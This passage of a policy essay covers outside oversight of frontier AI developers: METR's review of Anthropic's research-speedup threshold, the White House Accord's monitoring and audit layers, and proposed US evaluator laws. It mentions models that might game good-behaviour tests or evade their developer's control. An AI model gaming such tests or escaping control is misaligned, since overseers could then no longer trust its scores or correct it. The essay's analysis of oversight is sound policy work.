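Some of the models doing this work may never be released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were unreleased when METR published. Testing tied to a public release would start too late for such models, and would never start for a model the company kept internal.

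Companies can also use their models more intensively than any ordinary customer does. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, put companies' computing advantage at roughly 10,000 times. The figure is loose, but AISI has found that models can achieve considerably more when given more computing power. A short test could therefore underestimate what the same model does inside the company that built it.

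Governments could address part of this by starting the test window when a model becomes available to most of a company's employees. METR had those dates for Anthropic's models but did not ask to use the unreleased ones, so its study can't replace capability tests. A joint team would need both access to the models and information about how the company uses them.

Anthropic's risk reports show why outsiders need to see internal information. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress from AI-assisted research. In the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR used one of the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97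 times.

The public statement could have been literally true but misleading. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

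METR published on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, gave the company's uncertain view that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing was about the company and the card was about one model.

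METR's assessment may have hastened the announcement, but it probably wasn't the only cause. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold.

### Auditors hired by the companies

Anthropic invited METR in, but another company could refuse. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is meant to make outside checks more widespread.

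Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including during training. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

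The White House and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

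The order is a little odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but only if the company lets it.

The Accord covers models during training, so an auditor could in principle look at a system like Model 2 that the company doesn't sell. This is a significant advantage over testing only before release. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method and doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different checks.

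The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a light approach to regulation at a time of growing calls for stricter rules.

Critics quoted by Reuters object that companies choose their own reviewers. Reporting to an independent board committee reduces the problem somewhat, but the committee is still part of the company.

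Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may just have taught models to do well on those tests. She thinks standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements.

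This is a serious problem for the Accord, although it affects some claims more than others. An auditor can already check whether a live monitor catches a planted violation, or whether a test network is offline. The auditor can't yet certify that a model will never try to escape human control, and a clean audit shouldn't give the public that impression.

### Proposals for evaluators with legal backing

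Several proposals in the United States would give evaluators or regulators some legal power. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What could stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Auditors the company hires | Nothing in law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom companies may pay | A federal judge, at the department's request |
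| MONITOR Act | A new regulator within the Commerce Department sets up evaluations | Approval required before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could block a dangerous model |

Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's control, and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

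The draft's requirement of an imminent risk would be hard to meet with the evidence evaluators usually have. A team might find that a model can attack a hardened network in every run, but the team couldn't show that somebody was about to use the model that way. The draft would also override some state laws, so its weaknesses would matter more.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A company couldn't dismiss these evaluators for an unwelcome finding, and they could see models that it uses but never sells.

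The plan would need far more staff than the government's testing centre seems to have. METR used about two and a half people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. The same effort at each of the Accord's six signatories would take about 15 people, not counting any testing of models for hacking or biology. An earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its reported budget, and given it formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

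Government evaluators would also have conflicts of interest. Hatheway doubts that a federal review would be any better than company discretion if intelligence officials staffed it and industry influenced it. An administration could press evaluators to be lenient with a national champion it wants to succeed, or harsh with a company it is quarrelling with. And if the evaluators' evidence stayed secret, the public would have to trust their judgement, which is Cotra's complaint about private auditors.

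Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If models kept improving at hacking at the rate AISI estimated in February, they would by then be able to handle tasks about 14 times as long. The first evaluators would need different tests from those available when Congress passed the law.
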